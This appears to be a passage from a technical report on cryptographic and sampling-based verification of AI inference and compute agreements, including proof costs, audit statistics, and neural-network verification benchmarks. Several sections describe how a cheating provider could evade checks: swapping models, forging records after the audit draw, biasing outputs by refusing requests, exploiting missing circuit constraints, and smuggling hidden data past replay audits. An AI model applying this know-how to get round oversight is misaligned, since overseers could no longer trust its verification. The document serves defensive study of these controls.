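Xia and colleagues timed six provers and found that no single step dominates in all of them. When they ran zkLLM's code on a seven-billion-parameter model with 1,024 tokens, opening commitments took the most time, at 35.9% of the total. With 2,048 tokens, generating the witness (the record of every intermediate value) took the most, at 44.0%. When they tested another prover, Expander, on one transformer layer, the chained sumchecks took 80% to 85% of the time, while committing and opening together took at most 5.5%.

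A chip that speeds up only one step therefore has a limited effect. Suppose sumchecks take 40% of the proving time and a new design makes them eight times as fast. They then take 5% of the original time, but everything else still takes 60%, so the whole proof is only about 1.5 times as fast. Xia and colleagues cite a system called Chimera, which made sumchecks 7.96 times as fast but complete proofs only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast.

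More memory bandwidth would speed up only part of the proving work. On an A100, the speed of encoding data for a hash-based commitment depends on how fast the chip can move data. But simple sumchecks are limited by how many integer instructions the chip can start per second, and lookups lose time while threads wait for one another.

Xia and colleagues also reviewed twenty designs for faster proving hardware. Nine focus on operations that matter most in older proof systems, and none is built around the lookups that language models need. Only three of the twenty developers tested their designs on neural networks, and all three used convolutional networks, which are mainly used for images. Proof methods change so quickly that a specialised chip could be out of date before it ships.

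A system called TensorZKP avoids that risk by using the tensor cores of existing AI chips. It runs 36 times as fast as a conventional GPU prover, but its developers did not test it on a neural network either.

Another option is to run the model in a number format that the proof system can use directly, so that an ordinary run also produces the witness. In the zkLLM test with 2,048 tokens, eliminating the time spent producing the witness would make proving at most 1.8 times as fast.

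Better software can help too, though not reliably. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM's code, but the total time fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0, because two changes saved 2.3 and 1.3 seconds while the other two added 1.3 and 2.2. Solberg cut the time for a 4,096-token proof from 133 seconds to 106 by recording the GPU's instructions for one layer and replaying them for the others, and later changes brought it down to 92.5.

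Better software may be able to make Sable perhaps 1.6 to 2.5 times as fast on the same GPU. Solberg's cost model, which uses the chip's specifications, predicts 38 seconds for that proof and 254 seconds for the 16,384-token one, which actually took 398. The model's stated accuracy is only within a factor of two.

### The cost of one request and of a large service

The estimates below assume that a GPU costs $2.50 an hour, the public price Solberg uses for the RTX PRO 6000. An H100 may have a different price, which would change the FlashProve figures in proportion. The large service in this example answers ten million requests a day and keeps its proving GPUs busy around the clock.

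| | FlashProve, 1,024 tokens | Sable, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time to prove one request | 9.3 seconds, in a batch of 24 | 92.5 seconds, alone |
| Cost of the proof | 0.65 cents | 6.4 cents |
| Cost of running the model normally | 0.007 to 0.009 cents | About 0.07 cents |
| GPUs to answer ten million requests a day | 11 to 15 | About 120 |
| GPUs to prove them all | About 1,075 | About 10,700 |
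| Cost of proving them all | $65,000 a day | $640,000 a day |
| Size of the proofs | 188 terabytes a day | 1,400 terabytes a day |

The two columns don't show which system is cheaper, because the models and request lengths differ. Sable's cost also falls to 4.4 cents per request when it proves four at once. Neither column includes the cost of storing and sending the proofs or the customers' cost of checking them.

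Proving a single disputed answer is cheap. It costs about four cents with FlashProve, even without batching. An evaluator could have 10,000 short test answers proven for about $65. With the default setting, each proof would confirm only one token, which is enough for a one-token multiple-choice answer.

For the large service, FlashProve would raise the GPU bill from less than $1,000 a day to about $65,000 a day, or roughly $24 million a year. Proving only one request in a hundred would add about 70% to 95% to the original bill. A provider might accept that increase for medical or legal advice, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, but probably not for free chat.

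Even answers that nobody asks the provider to prove would take more GPU time. The provider may not know in advance which answers a customer will challenge, so it would have to run the integer model for everyone. Solberg's software takes 1.86 seconds to process a 4,096-token request, while SGLang at 8-bit precision takes about 1.06 seconds. Unless the integer software improves, every answer would take about 75% more GPU time.

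### Whether the cost will keep falling

The optimistic view is based on how quickly proofs have improved. Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM did in 2024. For Maverick, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast as the earlier proof. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how several groups had narrowed the gap over the previous two years. The report concludes that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

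Another improvement as large as Sable's over zkLLM would make proving an answer take only about twice as long as producing it, but some of the progress came from better chips, which also make ordinary inference faster. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 used for zkLLM. Other gains are hard to repeat. A developer who has already moved from 256-bit to 31-bit numbers cannot save as much that way again. Some of Sable's largest steps already use 83% to 88% of the GPU's memory bandwidth, so better code can't make them much faster.

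On the pessimistic view, an overhead of 70 to 95 times is too high for routine use, and well-tuned inference software will keep getting faster too. But Sable's results suggest that longer texts need not increase the overhead. Against Solberg's own software, the overhead fell from 50 times for 4,096 tokens to 41 times for 16,384, because the ordinary model also has to do more attention work on longer texts.

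A shared benchmark would help settle whether cryptographic proof is efficient enough to use. Xia and colleagues propose one with fixed models and input lengths, but it would also have to check every output token and compare each prover with the fastest available way of serving the same model on the same chip. If the overhead on such a test fell to about ten times, proving every answer could become practical for services where mistakes are expensive. If it stayed near 90 times after another generation of chips and provers, cryptographic proof would probably remain a tool for audits and disputes.

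The use of cryptographic proof also depends heavily on whether providers are willing to serve integer models. The loss of quality may be small enough for them to accept. On two standard tests, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics, Solberg's integer versions of the Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit originals. Nobody has published a similar comparison for a frontier model working on long tasks.

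## Must every answer be checked, or is a random sample enough?

If proving every answer takes too much computation, a provider could prove a few chosen at random. This would soon expose a provider that cheated regularly, but it would almost certainly miss a single altered answer. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that sampling suits agreements between states, because a state that has to hide its cheating fails as soon as one check catches it. Sampling offers little protection to a customer about to act on one piece of medical advice.

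### What a one per cent budget buys

Suppose a provider uses a share b of its inference computation for proofs, and each proof takes r times as much computation as the answer it covers. The provider can then prove a share p = b/r of its answers. Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. With b = 1% and r = 80, p is 0.01/80, or one answer in 8,000.

If the provider alters k answers and an auditor picks answers at random, the chance of catching at least one is

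1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For a single altered answer, this is about 0.01%. It rises to 12% for 1,000 altered answers, 63% for 8,000 and 95% for about 24,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes 3/p altered answers. Cheaper checks bring that number down quickly:

| Check | Computation per check, compared with the answer | Share checked with a 1% budget | Altered answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
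| Rerun in a single pass | One third | 1 in 33 | About 100 |
| Full rerun | The same | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Rerun on poorly suited hardware | 10 times | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Cryptographic proof | 80 times | 1 in 8,000 | About 24,000 |

The formula assumes that a check always detects an altered answer, but a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default. If a substitute model would have chosen the same token 80% of the time, four out of five checks on its answers would pass, and the provider could alter about 120,000 answers before the chance of detection reached 95%.

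### Which cheating a sample catches

A service with ten million requests a day could prove 1,250 of them on this budget. If it secretly sent a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model, it would alter 24,000 answers in about 35 minutes. This kind of partial swap is often hard to detect with black-box tests.

Altered answers take longer to detect at small services, because detection depends on the number of altered answers, not their share of the traffic. A reseller that handles 10,000 requests a day and alters a tenth of the answers would need 24 days to reach 24,000 altered answers.

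A sample of all traffic also gives little protection against cheating aimed at one customer. If a provider swapped every answer to a customer who sends 100 requests a day, general sampling would take about 240 days to reach a 95% chance of detecting it. Detection would be much faster if the customer chose which requests to check. One unbatched FlashProve proof a day would cost about $15 a year, and the customer would probably detect the swap within two weeks even if each proof had only a one-in-five chance of revealing it.

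None of this helps much when an intruder changes one payment instruction or one dosage. The provider could prove every answer in a high-risk category, or let customers demand a proof of any answer they doubt. A proof on demand costs only a few cents, but the customer has to suspect the answer first, and by then software may already have acted on it.

### Commit first, then draw

The provider has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it could answer everyone with a cheaper model, wait to see which records are selected, and replace those answers with ones from the model it promised. If the auditor checks one answer in 8,000, rerunning the selected ones would take very little compute. A regulator who never saw the original replies could not detect the forgery, though a customer who kept a replaced reply could expose it.

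Committing to a calculation takes far less work than proving it. In the system that *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes, the provider divides the model into blocks of layers, records the values passed between blocks and sends hashes of those values to the client. After the run, the client chooses which layers to verify. Verification checks first that the stored data still matches the hashes, then that the provider did the calculations correctly.

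The records also have to be complete and available. A cheating provider could leave altered answers out of the log or claim to have lost records the auditor asks for, so a missing record must count as a failed check. *EigenAI* (2026), a design that accepts answers by default and reruns disputed ones, guards against lost records by storing copies with several operators. Before the run, it also fixes everything that could affect the rounding.

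The draw also has to be unpredictable. Chan and colleagues use a verifiable random function, which produces a number that nobody can predict but anyone can check afterwards. If the provider generated the random numbers itself, it could keep changing an irrelevant detail of its commitment until the draw left out the work it had cheated on.

The auditor's machine may also be a weakness. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving it simple code that rarely changes, or having separate teams run several checking servers. An intruder would then have to compromise those servers as well as the one producing the answers.

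### How large the penalty has to be

A small chance of detection deters cheating only if getting caught is expensive. Chan and colleagues write the condition as

(1 − P) × gain < P × penalty,

where P is the chance of detection. If P is one in 8,000, the penalty has to be about 8,000 times the gain.

A small penalty is enough to deter ordinary cost-cutting. Running a 1,024-token request on Llama 4 Maverick costs less than a hundredth of a cent, so a penalty of one dollar for each detected swap would outweigh the saving. But if someone could gain a million dollars by altering one answer, the penalty would have to be about eight billion dollars. No penalty would deter an attacker who can't be identified or can't pay.

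A penalty also requires agreement about what counts as cheating. Cankaya points out that a mismatch could come from a deliberate violation, a software error or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. The deterrent weakens if cheaters can plausibly blame a malfunction. But if the other side treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will collapse. The parties therefore need to measure the usual rate of false alarms in advance and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. Cankaya notes that exact replay makes this easier because the provider can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

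### Sampling within one answer

The auditor can also check a random part of every answer. Song proposes this for providers that want to keep their normal floating-point software. After finishing the answer, the provider commits to the values from the run and proves a random selection of the calculations, with a small allowance for rounding. Calculations that take more compute are more likely to be selected.

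If a share σ of the work is wrong, k random picks reveal an error with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. At σ = 0.5, ten picks would miss every error about once in a thousand attempts. That would be too often for a proof that the provider produces alone, since it could retry until the picks miss the errors. Song allows for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts, which takes 105 picks from each of three pools, or 315 in total. When the random seed comes from outside, 153 picks are enough for a weaker guarantee.

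By default, this method is meant to catch only providers that get at least half of the work or half of the tokens wrong. A provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 picks, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times the resources. Song based the default on common ways providers save money. Switching to a smaller model makes nearly all the work wrong, and in one measurement, quantising the matrix multiplications affected 68% of the work. The guarantee explicitly excludes the case where a provider runs the whole model honestly and then changes one word.

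The method is also still slow. One proof with 153 picks took 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

### Attestation for every answer, proofs for a few

Hybrid schemes use a check that needs little computation on every answer and a more demanding one on a sample. Chan and colleagues' design combines attestation with random proofs. The customer can use each answer immediately, and a provider that later fails a proof loses its deposit.

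The design sets the chance of a random check at 1% or less. If each answer had a 1% chance of being checked, and a proof took 80 times as much computation as the answer itself, checking would add 80% to the total computation. The published procedure reduces this by making one random draw per batch and, if the batch is selected, proving one answer from it. With 100 answers in a batch, checking adds 0.8% to the computation, but each answer has a one in 10,000 chance of being proven.

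Chan and colleagues also rely on independent checkers who rerun answers and challenge wrong ones. The checkers would need the prompt, but the design encrypts it so that only the protected hardware can read it. They would also need the model's weights, so this part of the design suits open models better. The performance results come from simulations.

Even so, combining attestation with proofs makes up for some of each method's weaknesses. A provider with a stolen attestation key could forge a signature for every answer but not the proofs. Attestation also makes it harder to alter a single answer, unless the attacker has broken the hardware.

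### Limiting data centres to inference

In 2026, much of the debate about sampling concerned a possible agreement between the United States and China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. They could enforce the delay by letting data centres run approved models but not train new ones.

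The first proposed measure is to restrict communication. During training, machines exchange gradients, which contain an adjustment for every weight, while inference mostly moves text. If each rack of machines could send only ten megabytes a second, sending one update for a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours at one byte per weight.

Training methods that communicate less would weaken this limit. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model trained by machines in different places, compressed the updates 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 steps. With the same settings, machines training a trillion-parameter model would have to send about 27 gigabytes per update, which would take 46 minutes under the limit. If each step took ten seconds, they would train for five minutes between updates, so the limit would slow training only about tenfold. Nobody knows whether such methods work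 as well at that scale. The sceptical *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, consists largely of inference and needs little communication.

Another measure is to wipe each rack's memory regularly, so that it can't build up training progress between updates. The inspector fills the memory with data that a machine could reproduce only by storing it, then checks that the rack can return random pieces of it within a time limit. In a first test, the hardware company Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to wipe a rack, and more than 100 terabytes of storage could have escaped the wipe. Keeping storage drives outside the racks would avoid much of this problem.

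The third measure is replay. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting network taps on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic; the operator keeps the data, and the inspector gets only the hashes. The inspector then picks random records, and the operator has to submit the originals to a secure facility that reruns the computation. If the facility has 1% of the data centre's computing power and each rerun takes ten times as much computation as the original, it can check one computation in 1,000.

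Taps make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, though they don't directly prevent the work itself. Any output that an approved computation can't explain could fail a check. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well an approved computation predicts each output token. The better the prediction, the less hidden data the token can carry.

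Replay creates a conflict over who controls the machine that does it, because an inspector's machine could leak the operator's secrets, and the operator could hide what program its own machine is running. Cankaya proposes physically isolating the machine and repeating the calculation on hardware from both sides, so that neither has to trust the other's chips. The whole system should cost less than 10% of what the hardware it monitors costs, and ideally less than 1%.

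*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes how to check for training without revealing the program. A workload is compartmentalised if it splits into separate jobs that all start from the same frozen weights and code, each with a small input, a small output and limited computation. Inference fits this description, since even a million-token prompt is only about two megabytes. Each step of training depends on the results of earlier steps, which for a very large model can take up 10 to 20 terabytes, millions of times more than the prompt. The paper argues that no frontier training run could pass the test, even with an algorithm designed to evade it.

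Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a method that doesn't use replay. The method divides the data centre into small groups of machines, limits each group's traffic and sends incoming requests to groups at random. The random routing makes it harder to run training across several groups.

Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. According to *Fides*, which describes an open-source prototype of a network tap, Amodo Design divided the engineering work for taps and replay into 17 parts and found that only four were active.

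### Whether a millionfold overhead would be tolerable

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the disputed replay machine. Anthropic mentions checking limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use for its own machine. One argument is that even very slow proofs would be good enough, despite the usual objection that they take too much computing. If proving a token took a million times as much computing as generating it, an operator that used 0.1% of its computing on proofs could still prove one token in a billion. A cheater could then expect to send about a billion false tokens before getting caught. At about 17 bits each, these could carry roughly two gigabytes of hidden data, a small fraction of the 1,000 gigabytes that a trillion-parameter model's weights would take up at one byte per parameter.

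The main reply is that a token depends on everything before it, so the proof has to cover the whole context. With 10,000 tokens of context, the operator could prove only one token in ten trillion, so the hidden data could reach about 20 terabytes, enough for twenty copies of the weights.

The operator could commit to the KV cache (the stored results for earlier tokens) and prove only the latest step, which avoids proving the context again. But a false step could then hide data in the new cache entries too. At about 30 kilobytes per token, a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes.

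Newer systems change this calculation because they prove the whole text in one pass. Solberg needs about 90 times as much computing as well-tuned software does for the prompt and reply together. An operator that used 0.1% of its computing for proofs could therefore prove one request in 90,000. With 1,000-token replies, a cheater could expect to send about 90 million false tokens, or roughly 190 megabytes of hidden data, before getting caught. That is about a hundred thousand times less than the 20 terabytes that worried the critics.

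Rival states would also insist on keeping the weights secret, which rules out Solberg's proofs for now. Checking one random token in each sampled request with FlashProve would give a similar limit on hidden data, but only for short texts.

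## What does a passed check leave unproven?

If a provider proves every token of every answer and all the proofs pass, the customer knows that the weights behind a certain commitment, run by a fixed procedure on a given input, produce those answers. This doesn't show that the advertised model produced them. The commitment might contain another model, the service might run a different procedure for its users, or the proof system might have a flaw that lets false proofs pass.

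### Whose weights are in the commitment

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a zero-knowledge proof of inference ties an answer to the weights the provider committed to, not to any outside reference model. A provider could therefore commit to last year's model, advertise it as this year's and attach a valid proof to every answer.

If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from them and check that it matches. This also confirms that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, which Solberg's security proof assumes. For a closed model, Solberg suggests proving this once for each release.

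A commitment that hides the weights, like FlashProve's, is harder to match to a public model. It mixes in random data, so knowing the weights isn't enough to recompute it. The provider would have to show an auditor the random data or prove the match separately.

The developer of a closed model can expose a dishonest reseller by publishing the commitment to its weights under its own name. Producing a proof requires the weights, so the reseller must either pass on the developer's proofs or admit that it has none. But a customer who distrusts the developer learns only that the weights stay the same.

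That customer could learn more from an evaluation tied to the commitment. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*:

1. The developer runs the model on a test set and proves each answer. Each proof includes a hash of the weights.
2. The developer publishes the score with all the proofs, or with a single proof that the other proofs are valid and the score is right.
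3. When a customer later doubts an answer, the provider has to prove that answer too.
4. The customer checks that the new proof has the same hash as the evaluation.

The experiments used small models, from a handwritten-digit recogniser to nanoGPT, which imitates GPT-2. For one digit recogniser, the proofs for the whole test set took up less than 100 megabytes.

Publishing every proof reveals all the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. Proving only the final score keeps the answers private, but South and colleagues warn that it can hide important details. A face recogniser with a good average score might work much better on white men than on other people.

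An evaluator should choose the questions after the developer has committed to a model. Otherwise the developer could train the model on the questions, or try several versions and commit to the one with the best score.

The evaluation also stops applying once the weights change. Each FlashProve commitment covers only about 16.5 million requests, so even if the weights stay the same, the provider would eventually have to make a new commitment and show that it contains the weights the evaluator tested. Song's proposed commitment avoids this problem because it has no request limit.

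### The integer model and the model that users get

Proofs like FlashProve's and Solberg's cover an integer version of the model. If the service uses the usual floating-point version to answer users, even an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove its answers.

FlashProve's integer model picked a different next token from the 16-bit model 6.8% of the time on some test texts, so a provider that answered with the 16-bit model would fail about one in 15 single-token checks on those texts. If every token of a 100-token reply had to match, and the mismatches were independent, fewer than one reply in 1,000 would pass. The model's own replies would probably match more often than these test texts, but hardly often enough to pass reliably.

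The provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model to everyone, as Solberg's design requires. Customers then get a slightly different model. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original and with two common ways of quantising it to 8 bits:

| Version | Same next token as the original | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
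| 8-bit floating-point | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integers, SmoothQuant | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Solberg's integer model | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The provable version therefore differs more from the original than an ordinary quantised version does, although its test scores fall by less than two points. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys in attention raised the agreement to 88.6%, but Solberg's system cannot yet prove that version. An evaluator who wants results that apply to proven answers has to test the integer model, because the original model computes a different function.

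Song's sampling method lets providers keep their floating-point model. It checks each selected calculation using the inputs the provider recorded for it, so rounding errors can't build up from layer to layer. In Song's tests on five models, the method raised no false alarms in about 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations and 1.96 million rows of other results.

False alarms would weaken secrecy as well as harm honest providers. Song shows that if rounding makes some proofs fail, the pattern of failures reveals information about the hidden values inside the model.

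Any check that tolerates rounding error also lets a provider cheat a little. Attention often gives many earlier tokens very little weight, and a provider could skip them without changing the result by more than the rounding error. Song found that a provider running Qwen3-4B could avoid 12% to 15% of the computation this way on texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34% to 55% on texts of 16,000 to 32,000, if it knew exactly which tokens to skip. Checking one more intermediate value from the attention calculation lowered the second range to 19% to 37%.

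### Prompts, tools and refused requests

Solberg's verifier needs access to the service's hidden instructions, and the customer's software has to split the text into tokens itself, because the proof covers the tokens rather than the text.

Song's design keeps the instructions secret by including them in the commitment. A customer can check that the provider used the committed instructions but can't read them. The instructions might direct the model to recommend the provider's own products, and an auditor would have to read them to find out.

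If a model searches the web before answering, a proof can cover the text the model received, but Song explicitly excludes whether that text is true. A signature from the search company would show where the text came from, but not that it was accurate. Song's first version also leaves out text that other models produce, such as a summary of the main model's reasoning. Each of those models would need its own commitment.

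Solberg's proofs cover random sampling, unlike FlashProve's, but the provider can still bias the replies by refusing to answer some requests. If it wants a reply that the model gives only 10% of the time, it could refuse each request until the customer's random number, which helps to set the seed, leads to that reply. This would take ten attempts on average, and the final proof would still be valid. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt, or send their random numbers only under an arrangement that obliges the provider to answer.

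An honest provider sometimes has to refuse, because Solberg's integer model has no defined output if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range. If the weights are public, the customer can run the integer model and confirm that a value left the range.

### Equations that accept a wrong answer

A proof shows that the provider's numbers satisfy a list of equations and limits, which cryptographers call a circuit. If the designer leaves one out, a wrong answer may satisfy the rest and so have a valid proof.

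Softmax is a simple example. Software first subtracts the highest score from every score to keep the numbers small, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0, −1 and −2. It then takes the exponential of each. In Solberg's table for attention, exponentials are rounded to the nearest 1/1,024, which makes these three 1,024, 377 and 139 in units of 1/1,024. Dividing each by their total gives the three tokens weights of about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%.

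If the circuit checks only that no score is above the claimed maximum, a provider could claim a maximum of 8. The exponentials of −6, −7 and −8 round to 3, 1 and 0 units, so the weights become 75%, 25% and 0%. All the checks pass, even though the model has ignored the third token. The circuit also needs a check that the claimed maximum equals one of the scores.

Solberg's paper proves that each part of its circuit allows exactly one output, and that limits on the numbers rule out false answers that work only modulo the prime. Song tested a prototype against 14 kinds of cheating, and it rejected them all. Such tests can reveal a missing equation but can't show that none is missing.

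A computer can check a proof that a circuit is complete. Reservoir, an index of packages for the proof-checking language Lean, describes a project that does this for SP1, a proof system for general programs. SP1 runs programs written in RISC-V, a standard set of processor instructions with an official mathematical model. The Lean proofs show that if a row of numbers satisfies SP1's equations for an instruction, it contains the result that the official model specifies. They also show that the equations accept every correct input.

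### Hashes that a program can predict

Even with correct equations, a cheating prover who can predict the verifier's challenges may be able to get a false result accepted. Security proofs for the Fiat-Shamir method usually treat the hash function that produces the challenges as perfectly random, but a real hash function is a fixed program that the computation being proven could also run.

In 2025, the cryptographers Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this difference matters for a standard proof system based on GKR. For any hash function, they could build a program for which the verifier would accept a proof of a false result. They could also take an ordinary program and build another that always gives the same outputs, but for which a dishonest prover could get the verifier to accept any output.

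The attack needs a specially built program, so verifiers can defend against it by accepting only programs that independent reviewers have approved. The attacker's program must also calculate the hash, so designers can choose a hash that takes more steps than the program can carry out.

Solberg's system combines GKR with Fiat-Shamir, and its security proof assumes an ideal hash. The system's registry of constants and tables makes it harder for a provider to use a specially built program, but doesn't prove the assumption is safe for every circuit.

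### What FlashProve's team proved in Lean

Anthropic used its model Claude to help build FlashProve. Constantin reports that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs that Lean could check. These guarantees cover soundness, zero knowledge and completeness, where completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest provider's proofs.

These theorems are about a mathematical description of the protocol, but customers run a fast verifier written in C++. To connect the two, the team wrote a second, slower verifier in Lean. Pogorelec reports a Lean proof that this second verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof.

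The fast verifier's agreement with the Lean verifier is good evidence that the fast one works, but a cheat would look for an unusual proof on which the two disagree. In an important dispute, a customer could run the Lean verifier as well.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not all describe the same system. Someone has to compare them by hand, with the help of an interactive tool the team supplies. The prover, the program that produces the proofs, isn't formally verified. A bug there shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false answer, because the verifier doesn't rely on the prover being correct. But it could stop an honest provider from producing proofs, or leak information about the weights if the prover generated its random numbers badly.

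The company Succinct had already tried something similar with VEIL, its method for adding zero knowledge to other proof systems. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, used Claude to translate the main theorems from about 30 pages of unreviewed arguments into Lean and prove them. This took one to two times as much human time as writing the paper, whereas such work commonly takes ten times as much.

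The exercise found a mistake in the paper. One protocol hid its secrets only up to a tiny statistical error, not perfectly as the paper had claimed, though this made no difference in practice.

Claude's proofs needed little supervision, because Lean rejects incorrect proofs. Most of the human effort went into the definitions and theorem statements. Claude repeatedly confused the formal versions of "every lock has a key" and "one key opens every lock". It also defined cheating provers that lacked some of the information a real one would have by that stage. A theorem about these weaker provers can be correct and still give little protection. Dalal now recommends writing the definitions by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

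*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) discusses the same weakness in mathematics, where Lean can accept an AI's translation of a text even if the translation has a different meaning. For a proof system, whether the theorem describes the protocol that customers use matters more than whether the Lean proof follows the written argument, because any valid proof of the right theorem will do.

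Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and mentions that Lean itself has had a soundness bug. Song labels each technical claim as resting on a Lean proof, a proof on paper, an assumption or a measurement. The labels help an auditor decide what to check, though they don't make a claim true.

The gap between a Lean description and the running code may narrow. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. A similar proof for FlashProve's fast verifier could cover the program that customers run, though someone would still have to state correctly what that program should do.

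### Valid proofs of wrong answers

A valid proof of inference shows that the committed model produced an output, but that output can still be false or contain dangerous instructions. If the model invents a court case, the proof is still valid. An attestation from an unbroken chip, or a replay that matches every bit, wouldn't detect the mistake either. If someone hid a backdoor in the weights before the developer committed to them, every proof would confirm that the provider had used the backdoored weights correctly.

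A proven evaluation gives some evidence about a model's quality, but only on average. Suppose a model scores 90% on a medical exam, with a proof for every answer, and then answers 10,000 questions of similar difficulty each day. It would get about 1,000 of them wrong each day, and every wrong answer could have a valid proof.

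## How large a network and how rich a property can be verified?

A proven test score shows how a model performs on average, while formal verification can rule out a particular type of failure for every input in a range. In 2026, the leading tool solved all the problems it was given about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those about vision transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. Proofs about language models still cover either small models or very narrow claims.

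### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 edition, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. The limits range from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an average of an hour for an aviation network with 1.2 million inputs.

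All tools run on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools used one with a single A10G, a mid-range NVIDIA chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a group of problems) gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so a perfect score was 2,400.

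| Place in 2026 | Tool | Score | Problems solved, out of 3,373 | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | Did not enter |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 3 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 2 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 5 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | Did not enter |

Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 came from other people, and α,β-CROWN got full marks on all of them. Its developers proposed the other seven, which could have given them an advantage, but the only points the tool lost were on three of those.

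Vibecheck came a close second. Its two developers had AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write the code over two months. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, looks for a counterexample with a standard attack and then tries bound propagation without splitting the problem into cases. It solved 46% of the problems, so nearly half of the competition can be solved without more elaborate methods.

The 2025 competition was smaller, with seven ranked tools and 16 main benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Scores from the two years are not comparable because the problems changed. The organisers would like to add benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year.

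### What the winning tool could solve

The table covers about half of the main benchmarks. "Solved" means that α,β-CROWN correctly proved or refuted the property.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice the network gives | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the right label | 1,080 | 100% |
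| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 33,000 to 37 million | Mainly that prediction errors stay within limits | 194 | 100% |
| Indoor robot camera (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label survives tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre | 100 | 99% |
| Image generator (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | The car in the generated picture is about as far away as requested | 21 | 95% |
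| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | The label survives small changes to every pixel | 200 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The same | 45 | 80%, all by counterexample |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | The label survives changes to one pixel, several or all of them | 18 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives changes of 1/255 of the brightness range to every pixel | 200 | 62% |

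The tools have become much faster on the collision-avoidance problems. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some attempts took days and others never finished. The time limit is now 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN solves many of the problems in about two seconds.

How hard a network is to verify depends less on its size than on how many of its inputs can vary and which operations it uses. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and several tools solved all of its problems. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification (2021)* reported that tools could handle networks of up to a million neurons, but that most work concerned small changes to images.

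The shares for photographs would probably be higher for randomly chosen pictures, because the people who proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks first removed the pictures that a basic version of CROWN could verify. The traffic-sign networks are unusual because most of their weights can be only +1 or −1, and their neurons jump between two values instead of changing gradually. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples for these networks, but no tool proved any property.

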